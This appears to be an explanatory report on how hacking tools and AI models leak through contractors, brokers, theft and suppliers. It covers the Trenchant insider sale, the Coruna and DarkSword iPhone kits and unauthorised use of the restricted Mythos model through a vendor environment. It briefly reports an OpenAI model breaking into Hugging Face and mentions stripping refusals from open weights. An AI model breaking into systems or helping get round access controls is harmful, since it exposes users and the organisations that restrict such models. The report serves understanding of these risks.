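# How offensive cyber capabilities leak through contractors, published research and open-source releases, including AI models

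## What is an offensive capability, and how can one leak?

Offensive cyber capabilities are the exploits, hacking tools and AI models that let someone break into computer systems. Intelligence agencies use them to read a target's messages, militaries to disable equipment, and criminals to steal and extort. Security firms use many of the same tools to test their clients' defences. Governments build some capabilities in-house and buy many others. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of how the United States and China acquire hacking tools, cites Google's analyses of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Google attributed around half of those it detected in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers.

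A capability leaks when it passes from the people meant to hold it to anyone else. An employee may sell it, a thief may copy it, or a broker may pass it to a second buyer without telling the first. The term also covers deliberate publication. A researcher who posts working code, or a company that puts an AI model online for anyone to download, makes it available to attackers too, whatever the intention.

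### Flaws, patches and exploits

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or hardware that someone can misuse. Suppose a hospital takes bookings through a program whose login page admits anyone who leaves the password blank. The program's maker corrects the mistake with an update, called a patch. Until the maker knows of the flaw and has a patch ready, the flaw is a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* more narrowly, as an attack on a previously unknown flaw.) Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since. An n-day usually has a patch, but the patch protects only those who install it. A hospital that puts off the update for two months is worse off than before the flaw was public, because more people now know about the blank password.

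An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to control or access a system. For the booking program, that would be a short script that logs in and opens the patient records. A proof of concept is published code that shows an exploit is possible. It might log in, print "success" and stop.

Real exploits take far more work than this. According to DeSombre Bernsen, a developer who has found a flaw still has to learn whether it is useful, whether the exploit works every time, whether it would alert the target, and which versions of the product it works on. An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time research and engineering. If the product's maker finds and patches the flaw during that time, the exploit loses much of its value.

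Attackers can rarely take over a modern phone or corporate system with a single exploit, so they link several into an exploit chain. On a phone, the first might run code inside the web browser, the second break out of the walled-off area in which the browser runs, and the third take over the operating system. Buyers pay most for complete chains, and the top prices go to those that work remotely, need no click from the victim, survive on the device and are seldom detected. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, reports that the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered $5–7 million in 2024 for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. A patch for one link can disable the whole chain until somebody finds a replacement.

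### Models, weights and harnesses

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and someone would have to copy them to run the model elsewhere. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models open source, although most developers don't release the training code and data. A restricted model is available only to approved users, or only through a service its developer monitors. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved users because of its hacking ability.

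Weights do nothing by themselves. An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for carrying out long tasks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples, and collects evidence that the harness greatly affects how well a model performs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of 50 mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. That comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so some of the gap may come from one harness letting the model work longer. On a different benchmark, an older model, GPT-4o, solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one.

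Still, a thief who copied a model's weights without its harness would probably have a less capable system than the developer's, though it is hard to say by how much. Developers train some models together with a particular harness, which would widen the gap. But the thief wouldn't have to build a harness from scratch, because OpenCode, the weaker harness in the first comparison, is open source, and so are several others.

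### Four things that can leak

The effects of a leak depend heavily on what gets out. A description of a flaw, a finished exploit, a set of model weights and a login to a hosted model differ in whether the original holder can take them back, whether a patch makes them useless, and what the recipient needs to use them.

| What leaks | Can the holder recall it? | Does a patch make it useless? | What the recipient needs |
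|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a flaw or technique | No | For a single flaw, yes, on updated systems; a general technique survives | The skill to build an exploit |
| Working code | No | Yes, on updated systems | Enough skill to run it and fit it to the target |
| An AI model's weights | No | No | Hardware, and the skill to host the model |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, by closing the account | The developer can change the model or its filters for every user at once | The ability to write prompts |

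Of the things that can leak, knowledge takes the most skill to use. Security experts told DeSombre Bernsen that thousands of people worldwide can probably find zero-days and write exploits for them, and that only a few hundred could be trained to do it well. New graduates need a year or more of further training before they produce anything a firm can sell. So a leaked description of a flaw is very useful to a state agency but of little use to most criminals. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, recorded one such leak, in which the American technology company F5 disclosed that state-backed intruders had stolen source code and details of undisclosed flaws. F5 could patch the flaws it knew about, but the intruders can go on searching the source code for flaws that F5 has missed.

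Someone who obtains working code does not have to do the expert work of writing it. The code then loses value as owners update their systems, which can be slow. DeSombre Bernsen found that China's agencies keep using an exploit as an n-day against systems whose owners have not updated them. An intrusion tool usually also includes the malicious program that the exploit delivers and the system through which the operator sends that program commands. A patch closes the flaw but leaves these other parts usable with the next exploit.

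Weights, by contrast, are hard to withdraw. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites hosting models can take copies down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere or may have kept one. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are out, which makes misuse a shared international problem. Software makers can patch each flaw that a leaked model finds, but patches don't remove the model's ability to look for others.

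The skill needed to use weights depends on the purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts potential misusers by what they can do with a model, from least to most capable. The first level is people who can only type prompts into an existing service. The next three are people who can run a model on their own machines, people who can build tools and automated workflows around one, and people who can alter the weights themselves. Weights are directly useful only to people at the second level or above. But one capable person can run a model and let others use it, so this barrier may be lower than it looks.

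Hosted access needs the least skill and leaves the developer with the most control. Zhang lists what the developer can still do: update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user, or shut the whole system down. It can do none of this after releasing the weights. But closing an account after a few weeks of improper access does not remove what the user has already saved, such as an exploit the model wrote. The user can also train a second model on saved answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities, which is called distillation, and the developer cannot revoke that second model.

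### Two supply chains

The people meant to hold a capability seldom all work in one organisation. A government hacking tool starts with an agency that wants to get into a certain kind of device. The agency contracts a large defence company (a prime contractor) such as L3Harris, RTX or Peraton. The prime contractor passes any parts of the work it cannot do itself to subcontractors, often small research firms or individual researchers. Firms that lack an exploit they need for a tool may buy it from an exploit broker, a company that buys exploits from their finders and resells them.

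*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker typically sells a single component, while a reseller packages a finished product with training and support, often for customers the original vendor cannot or will not serve openly. Either may sell to another intermediary. In 2021, for example, Bangladesh acquired surveillance technology that had gone from a reseller in the Intellexa group, the maker of Predator spyware, to a Swiss broker operating out of the British Virgin Islands.

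With each sale, an exploit's price rises and it becomes harder to know who has it. A former official of the US cyber director's office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell an exploit for $100,000, while the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. On a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, DeSombre Bernsen said that a seller who uses a middleman does not "necessarily know who will end up using your zero day". The buyer also cannot check whether anyone else has bought the same exploit.

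The second chain starts with an AI developer. Data vendors supply training examples and may learn from the work which skills the developer is trying to teach. Evaluators test a model before release, and some developers give them full access to do so. Cloud hosts run the data centres that store the model's weights. The developer's programmers rely on software dependencies, which are packages of code that outsiders write and maintain. An attacker who corrupts or imitates one of these packages can reach the machines of whoever installs it. CERT-EU noted a fake package that posed as Anthropic's Claude tool in a public code library.

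In the government chain, suppliers build much of the capability and pass it up to the agency, so a small firm may hold an exploit before its customer does. In the AI chain, the developer builds the capability, and suppliers handle it, test it or work close to it. An evaluator with a login poses a very different risk from a cloud host that stores the weights. Bengio and colleagues write that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, although an undetected theft would not be on record.

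### Three intervals

A leak's history has three intervals: from the capability's creation to its escape, from its escape to its first hostile use, and from its first hostile use to widespread use. In an invented example, a contractor finishes an exploit in January. An employee secretly sells a copy in June, investigators catch someone attacking a company with it in September, and several criminal gangs have it by the following March. The intervals are five, three and six months.

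Different defences apply to each interval. Vetting staff and guarding networks can lengthen the first. During the second, a holder who has noticed the loss can warn the software's maker, so that a patch is ready before the attacks start. During the third, defence depends on how fast ordinary users install that patch. If a model's weights have leaked, warning the maker of one product does not help much, and defenders have to use the second interval to find and fix flaws in software generally.

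The dates are often unreliable. When a researcher publishes code or a company releases weights, the date of escape is public. When an insider sells an exploit, the holder may learn of it years later or not at all. The recorded date of first hostile use is the date of first detected use, so the second interval is often shorter than recorded. "Widespread" has no agreed threshold, and one analyst may count attacking groups while another counts victims. Time to exploit, a common statistic, differs slightly from the second interval. It runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack came first.

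It can also be hard to tell whether a leak happened at all. Two researchers can find the same flaw independently, which is called a bug collision, and DeSombre Bernsen reports that collisions are becoming more common because so much of the world uses products from a few large companies. When an agency's exploit turns up in someone else's hands, the seller can say that another team also found the flaw, and the agency has only the seller's word for it. Presumably some sellers who say this are telling the truth and others have resold the exploit.

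### Why most of these tools are dual-use

A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses. Most offensive capabilities are dual-use because the people who test defences have to do much of what attackers do. In penetration testing, experts attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. They may not persuade anyone to fix a flaw just by saying it is dangerous. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a paper on export controls for intrusion software, points out that showing a flaw exists often requires building the exploit. Defenders then use that exploit to judge how urgent the flaw is and to check that the patch works.

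Attack and defence also draw on the same people and similar AI models. Hacking contests, and bug bounty programmes in which companies pay for reports of flaws in their products, teach the skills that government hacking requires, and both defensive firms and exploit vendors recruit from them. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for zero-days so that makers can patch them, but an attacker could use a similar tool to find zero-days to exploit. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that when an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped to contain the breach.

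Attackers and defenders have somewhat different needs. Zhang points out that an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Attackers also want features that a tester can usually do without, such as staying hidden for months or surviving a restart, and these features help raise the price of an exploit chain. This leaves some room for rules that treat a bare proof of concept differently from a finished intrusion tool. The distinction helps much less with AI models, because a model that can write a proof of concept can often be pushed towards writing a finished tool. In many cases, tester and attacker run the same code against the same flaw and differ only in whether they have the owner's permission, which the code doesn't record.

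## How do government hacking tools escape through contractors and brokers?

Government hacking tools have escaped in four main ways. An employee sells a copy, a customer or broker passes one on, a thief steals the files and publishes them, or a target catches the tool in use and reuses it. Cases often combine these. For example, a tool that an employee sells may then pass through several brokers, and usually only one or two of the steps become public.

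### An insider sale: Peter Williams and Trenchant

The best-documented insider case is Peter Williams's. Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, the unit of the defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker contracted to pay him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 87 months in prison.

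The broker was Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned the same day. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, notes that the firm openly claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

The sales looked much like ordinary exploit contracts. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, describes their terms. Williams signed as "John Taylor" and agreed a price of about $240,000 for the first tool, with a further payment once the broker confirmed that it worked and another if he kept it working after the software's maker made changes. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised higher prices for phone exploits, and that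 December Williams signed a $2 million contract for a single tool.

The support terms made the leak worse than a one-off theft, because a seller who still works for the developer can supply a new version of the tool that gets around a patch.

Trenchant had not discovered the thefts by October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, when it learned from the FBI that a foreign broker had some of its code. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the company then put Williams, who had just become general manager, in charge of the person running its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an isolated device.

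In February 2025 Williams suspended a Trenchant developer, whom the company later fired. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He told the news site TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones. The court documents do not say whether Williams tried to shift the blame onto the developer.

Williams meanwhile kept selling. In June 2025, he signed a $500,000 contract and delivered the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. At a second meeting in August, the agents showed him his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

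Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which helps against outside hackers. But Williams was allowed to use the network, and his "super user" rights let him see the tools and the logs of everyone's activity. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial pressure. Prosecutors said he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the period of the thefts, and blamed a taste for luxury.

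The damage he did is much harder to measure. The $35 million figure in coverage of the case began as Williams's own estimate to the FBI of what two of the eight items were worth. Prosecutors then asked for that sum in restitution. The Department of Justice announced $1.3 million at the sentencing, and Zero Day reported that the court would decide restitution at a later, closed hearing. The victim-impact statements from Trenchant and the US intelligence community are also secret.

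Some of the code spread further. US officials said that Operation Zero resold tools to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams found out that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. The public record does not show who was attacked with the code. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices, but that figure describes potential reach rather than the number of victims.

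Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, which Trenchant could have sold to any customer without government permission, and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew they would go to the Russian government. The US Department of Justice said the components were meant only for the US government and select allies. The lawyer's second argument may explain why prosecutors charged Williams with theft of trade secrets rather than a more serious crime. But it is a weak defence of his judgement, since the broker advertised who its customers were.

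### Resale and reuse: the Coruna iPhone kit

The Williams case clearly shows a sale but almost nothing about what the buyers did. By contrast, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) documents three successive users of the iPhone hacking kit Coruna but does not establish how it got from one to the next.

Coruna is an iPhone exploit kit containing 23 exploits, combined into five complete chains that together cover iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first captured parts of a chain in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer, Google found the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone owners in one location. At the end of the year, the kit appeared on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. A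 financially motivated group operating from China was behind these sites, and it attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones regardless of their location.

So the attacks became less selective as the kit spread, which makes sense given what each user wanted. Spies have a reason to use a tool sparingly because they lose access if somebody notices it, while a criminal with an ageing kit earns more by reaching as many phones as possible before their owners update. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* reports that iVerify, a mobile security firm that analysed the kit, counted at least 42,000 affected devices.

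The criminals also used the exploits to install their own malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that this program lacked the features expected of a surveillance vendor's product. The program searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and took data from cryptocurrency apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the exploits came with extensive documentation in native English. Whoever adapted the kit for theft did not need to know how to write the exploits.

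None of the three users needed a zero-day. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw anyone use Coruna against them. Apple patched one of the main browser flaws in January 2024, thirteen months before the first sighting. When Google describes a market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, it therefore probably means exploits that started out as zero-days and kept some value after the flaws were patched. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws. Google also warns that the kit's buyers now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly discovered flaws.

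A vendor or customer might have resold the kit, somebody might have stolen it, or a later user might have collected it from an earlier user's websites, which sent the exploits to visitors' phones. But the criminals had left a debug version on one site, a developer's build in which the exploits' internal code names were readable. A group that had only copied what the websites sent out would probably not have had this build, which suggests that somebody handed over or lost the developers' own files.

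### Who built Coruna?

Press coverage has tended to merge the claims that Coruna descends from an earlier espionage tool, that Trenchant built it, and that Williams sold it. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

The earlier tool was used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported only that two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as Triangulation. Kaspersky at first argued that this did not establish a connection, because details of both flaws had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code.

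Kaspersky changed its mind after analysing the code. Its *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's five exploits for the kernel, the core of the operating system, is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four share its framework and much of its code. Kaspersky (2026) then said it was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both Coruna and Triangulation. Kaspersky was a victim of Triangulation and has long quarrelled with the US government, but its finding rests on specific features of code that other firms also have, and it does not name a government. This is the best-supported of the three claims.

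The case for an American origin is more circumstantial, and Google does not name a developer. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told CyberScoop that comments in the code reminded him of the insider jokes of US-based programmers. He calls US origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The Russian government blamed Triangulation on the United States in 2023, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) declined to comment on that accusation.

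The evidence for Trenchant's involvement in particular comes from two former L3Harris employees. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes TechCrunch's report of their claim that Trenchant had developed Coruna "at least in part". Both knew the company's iPhone tools, so they were in a position to recognise Coruna, but they spoke anonymously, and the report gives no document or code that others could check.

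The post adds that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold the kit to the Russian government. This goes beyond what the court heard. Prosecutors have never said what software Williams's eight items attacked, and the buyer was a broker. The dates fit, since Kaspersky found checks in the code for an iOS version released in December 2023, when Williams was in the middle of his sales. But they would fit just as well if another employee had leaked the code or a lawful customer had lost its copy. The first user Google saw was a surveillance vendor's customer, and the suspected Russian group appeared only months later. If Williams was the source, either the kit had already passed from Operation Zero to somebody else or Google missed some earlier Russian use. Both could easily have happened, but for now the link to Williams is a plausible guess.

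### DarkSword: one chain, several customers

Two weeks after Google's report on Coruna, its Threat Intelligence Group published *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), which describes a second iPhone exploit chain held by several groups. The chain uses six flaws and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, all newer than the versions Coruna attacks. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple patched most of them before iOS 26.3, which fixed the rest.

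| Kit | First seen by Google | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | February 2025 | Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Not published |
| Coruna | Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian espionage group UNC6353 | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Coruna | End of 2025 | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Visitors to fake finance websites, in any country |
| DarkSword | Early November 2025 | UNC6748, a group Google has not identified | Users in Saudi Arabia |
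| DarkSword | Late November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor | Users in Turkey |
| DarkSword | December 2025 or earlier | UNC6353 again | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| DarkSword | January 2026 | Another customer of PARS Defense | Users in Malaysia |

Coruna took most of a year to pass from a vendor's customer to criminals. Three users of DarkSword appeared within about two months, while some of its flaws were still zero-days. DarkSword therefore looks more like a product sold to several customers at once than a tool that one holder lost control of, although Google does not say who built or sold it.

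The differences between the copies fit that explanation. Each of the three groups installed a different malicious program. UNC6748's loader, the part that picks the right exploit for the phone, contained mistakes, and one of its updates appeared to date from months before the group used it. PARS Defense's loader chose correctly and encrypted the exploits in transit. The suspected Russian group's copy did not support iOS 18.7, although the other copies did and the group was still running its campaign in March 2026. The group may have bought an older version, or one without updates.

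UNC6353 is also the only group known to have used both kits. It obtained two separate iPhone exploit chains within about half a year, and nothing published suggests that it wrote either of them. Losing one kit to a patch is probably only a temporary setback for a group with that kind of access to the market. Google thinks other vendors or attackers probably have DarkSword too.

### Theft and publication: the Shadow Brokers and Hacking Team

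A broker has a reason to limit how many people hold an exploit, because each extra copy makes discovery more likely and lowers the price. If a thief publishes the exploit, anyone can get it. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a collection of NSA hacking tools online, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. The WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world 28 days later, and the NotPetya attack followed that June. Nextgov attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia.

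Microsoft had issued a patch in March, a month before the release, so EternalBlue was already an n-day when it became public. Owners of Windows computers had almost two months to install the patch before WannaCry, but a great many had not. The case is as much about slow updating as about the leak. But the leak still gave a finished, reliable exploit to attackers who had not been seen using one built from the patch in the preceding month.

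Cole told CyberScoop that Coruna could be another "EternalBlue moment". If Coruna is American, it resembles EternalBlue more in its origin than in its effect. EternalBlue let malicious code spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything, and WannaCry hit more than 200,000 machines within days. Coruna infects only phones whose owners visit a particular website, and iVerify counted 42,000 devices after most of a year of known use.

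Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. People often cite the case as a warning about contractors, and just as often about agencies, but the evidence doesn't show which is right.

In July 2015 an intruder breached Hacking Team, a private Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published its internal emails, source code and exploits for unpatched flaws. Criminals were using one of the exploits within days. A vendor like this is an attractive target because it stores working tools and customer names in the same place. The business survived the breach. Uren relays a 2025 report that Memento Labs, the company formed from Hacking Team's remains, had been linked to recent Chrome zero-days and to spying on organisations in Russia and Belarus.

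### Capture during use

Using a tool exposes it to the target. Kaspersky found Triangulation when it noticed something odd about several iPhones while monitoring traffic on its own office Wi-Fi. It investigated for more than six months, recovered exploits for four zero-days and told Apple, which issued patches. It also published its findings. With Coruna, some of the criminals' websites were still online when Google's report came out, so Kaspersky's researchers were able to download and decrypt every component.

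Kaspersky used what it caught to get the flaws fixed, but a hostile group could do the same work and keep the results for its own use. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had used versions of NSA-linked tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA operation. Symantec could not prove this, and it was also possible that Buckeye had stolen the tools or got them from an insider.

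If the suggestion is right, the NSA lost control of the tools by using them. No contractor or employee did anything wrong, and staff vetting would not have prevented the loss. The tools would also have escaped before the Shadow Brokers released them. The first major attack came 28 days after that release, but another state may already have been using related tools for a year. Rebuilding an exploit from traffic takes expert skill, so capture probably helps state groups before it helps criminals.

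### What does contracting itself add?

Governments use contractors because most of their agencies can't build the hacking tools they need. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate need for these tools but lack the size or skills to develop them. Uren says agencies don't share tools because their goals differ. The NSA wants covert access that lasts for years, so it is reluctant to lend an exploit to an agency that may expose it in a short operation. The FBI usually wants evidence for an arrest and may have to defend its methods in court. Uren thinks it isn't realistic for governments to bring all the work in-house.

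Contracting increases the number of organizations that hold a hacking tool. A tool that an agency builds for itself starts with one holder, while a contractor's tool has at least two, and more if several allied governments buy it. Trenchant sold individual components as well as complete products, according to Zero Day, so several customers' tools could contain the same code. Uren notes that state hackers have also targeted security researchers, including some at Trenchant.

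Staff also move from intelligence agencies to contractors. Former Australian intelligence officers and exploit developers from allied agencies founded Linchpin Labs, one of the two firms that became Trenchant in 2018. Williams left Australia's signals intelligence agency for a firm reported to be Linchpin, and became head of Trenchant after L3Harris had bought it. The industry gets most of its skills through such moves, and Williams's earlier career gave little reason to suspect him. But each move adds to the number of people outside government who know what the tools do and which buyers would pay for them.

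The clearest difference between contractors and agencies is probably the resale value of their tools. A contractor's exploit already has a price, a standard contract and rival buyers, and the contractor's managers deal with these every day. Williams could negotiate with Operation Zero much as he might have with a lawful customer. An agency programmer could approach the same broker, but would usually know less about the market. The Williams case was unusual, though. Zero Day says that earlier sales by people who also supplied NATO governments generally involved independent researchers selling their own work to countries on good terms with the United States, such as Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

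The FBI knew about the Trenchant leak before Trenchant did, so in that sense the government had better visibility than the contractor. But the FBI learned of the leak only after the code had reached a foreign broker, and Trenchant then let its general manager, Williams, oversee the inquiry. If a customer had been able to inspect the network's logs without going through Trenchant's management, it might have caught him earlier.

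Leaks also come from the agencies' own staff, with no contractor or sale involved. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of CIA documents about hacking tools. The source was Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had worked on such tools. A jury convicted him in 2022.

A second agency case came from carelessness. *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident* (Paganini, 2017) relays claims by anonymous sources that Russian intelligence stole NSA tools in 2015 from an employee's computer, which ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. The computer had picked up malware from a program for unlocking a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Kaspersky denied any direct part in the theft. According to Fortune (2017), the company said it had obtained source code in a 2014 episode, which it assumed was the same one. It also said that its chief executive had ordered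 the copy destroyed and that no third party had seen it. The two accounts disagree about how the Russians got the tools, if they did, but in both, NSA code had ended up on a badly protected computer.

These cases are not enough to tell whether agencies or contractors leak more. Nobody outside government knows how many people at each have access, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The known cases are also a skewed sample. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted attention, while Williams and his buyer wanted secrecy and kept it for two and a half years. If most contractor leaks are sales and most agency leaks are publications, the public record understates the contractors' share. Uren thinks secrets are arguably less likely to leak from intelligence agencies, which seems reasonable, but these cases can't confirm it.

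Uren expects governments to respond to the Williams case by tightening personnel security at firms that sell to responsible customers, and thinks this is better than restricting those firms. That seems right for Trenchant. Williams's thefts would have been harder if no one person could both copy the tools and supervise the logs, and the same rule would make sense at the CIA. Tighter personnel security would do much less about Coruna and DarkSword. The earliest known holders of those kits include surveillance vendors and their customers, and a vendor that sells an exploit chain to several governments may be spreading it as a normal part of its business, even if every employee follows the rules.

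## How do restricted AI models escape through suppliers and staff?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to about 40 companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software first. A few outsiders were reportedly using the model the day it was announced. As at Trenchant, the leak involved somebody with legitimate access, though nobody seems to have been selling anything.

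### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

An unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. Bloomberg's reporters relied on documents and one anonymous source. The group also gave them screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The group's members belong to a private Discord community that looks for unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data.

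Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems a supplier uses for its work with the model. The company also said it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

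Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the group had gained access. It didn't name the vendor and, according to Techopedia, hadn't said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a person connected with the group told Bloomberg the group could also use other unreleased models. That claim remains unconfirmed. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

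Nobody has reported an attack by the group. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes its use of Mythos as harmless, and The AI Track says the members avoided hacking partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. This account is probably true, since people who collect unreleased models have little reason to attack anyone, but it rests on what the group told a reporter. Anthropic or its vendor may have logs that would show how the group used Mythos, but neither has released them.

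Unauthorized users could do serious harm with the model. Jungco reports that in testing it completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would usually take human professionals days.

A developer that hosts a model can cut off an improper user, but it has to notice the user first. When Bloomberg published its story, the group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access. An equally discreet criminal might have kept access as long, although prompts for a real intrusion would probably have stood out more than the group's.

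David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies. He also thought that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. His explanation of the leak seems right. His claim about China is a guess that no public evidence directly supports, but a defender could reasonably assume it, since an intelligence service could recruit or hack a contractor more easily than hobbyists could.

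### The Mercor breach and the software behind it

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training material for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported when Mercor confirmed the breach in early April.

On 24 March, after an attacker had taken over a maintainer's account, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM is a widely used free library that connects applications to AI services. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's developers think the attack probably came through Trivy, a security tool they used in their release process to check software for known flaws.

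Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" caught in the LiteLLM attack. That makes the attack the likely cause of the breach, although the explanation is Mercor's own and the company was still investigating at the time. It is also unclear who has the data. The Record reports that the LiteLLM attack was tied to a group called TeamPCP, but a different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's files. Mercor did not immediately respond to questions about that claim.

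It is less clear which AI companies lost material. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects but checked whether the thieves had reached its proprietary datasets, and told reporters that the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) relays WIRED's reporting that the thieves may have taken details of how the companies train their models. It also mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

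None of the three AI companies is known to have confirmed losing its own secrets. The Mythos case is probably the best evidence that information about Anthropic leaked, because the group reportedly used Mercor material to gain access.

If that report is right, a compromised security tool helped strangers use a restricted hacking model two weeks after the malicious LiteLLM releases. Anthropic could write security terms into its contracts with Mercor and with the vendor whose environment the group used, but it could not impose them on the volunteers and companies that maintain the free software its suppliers install. However, nobody has established how much the Mercor material mattered, and the group may have needed only the contractor's access.

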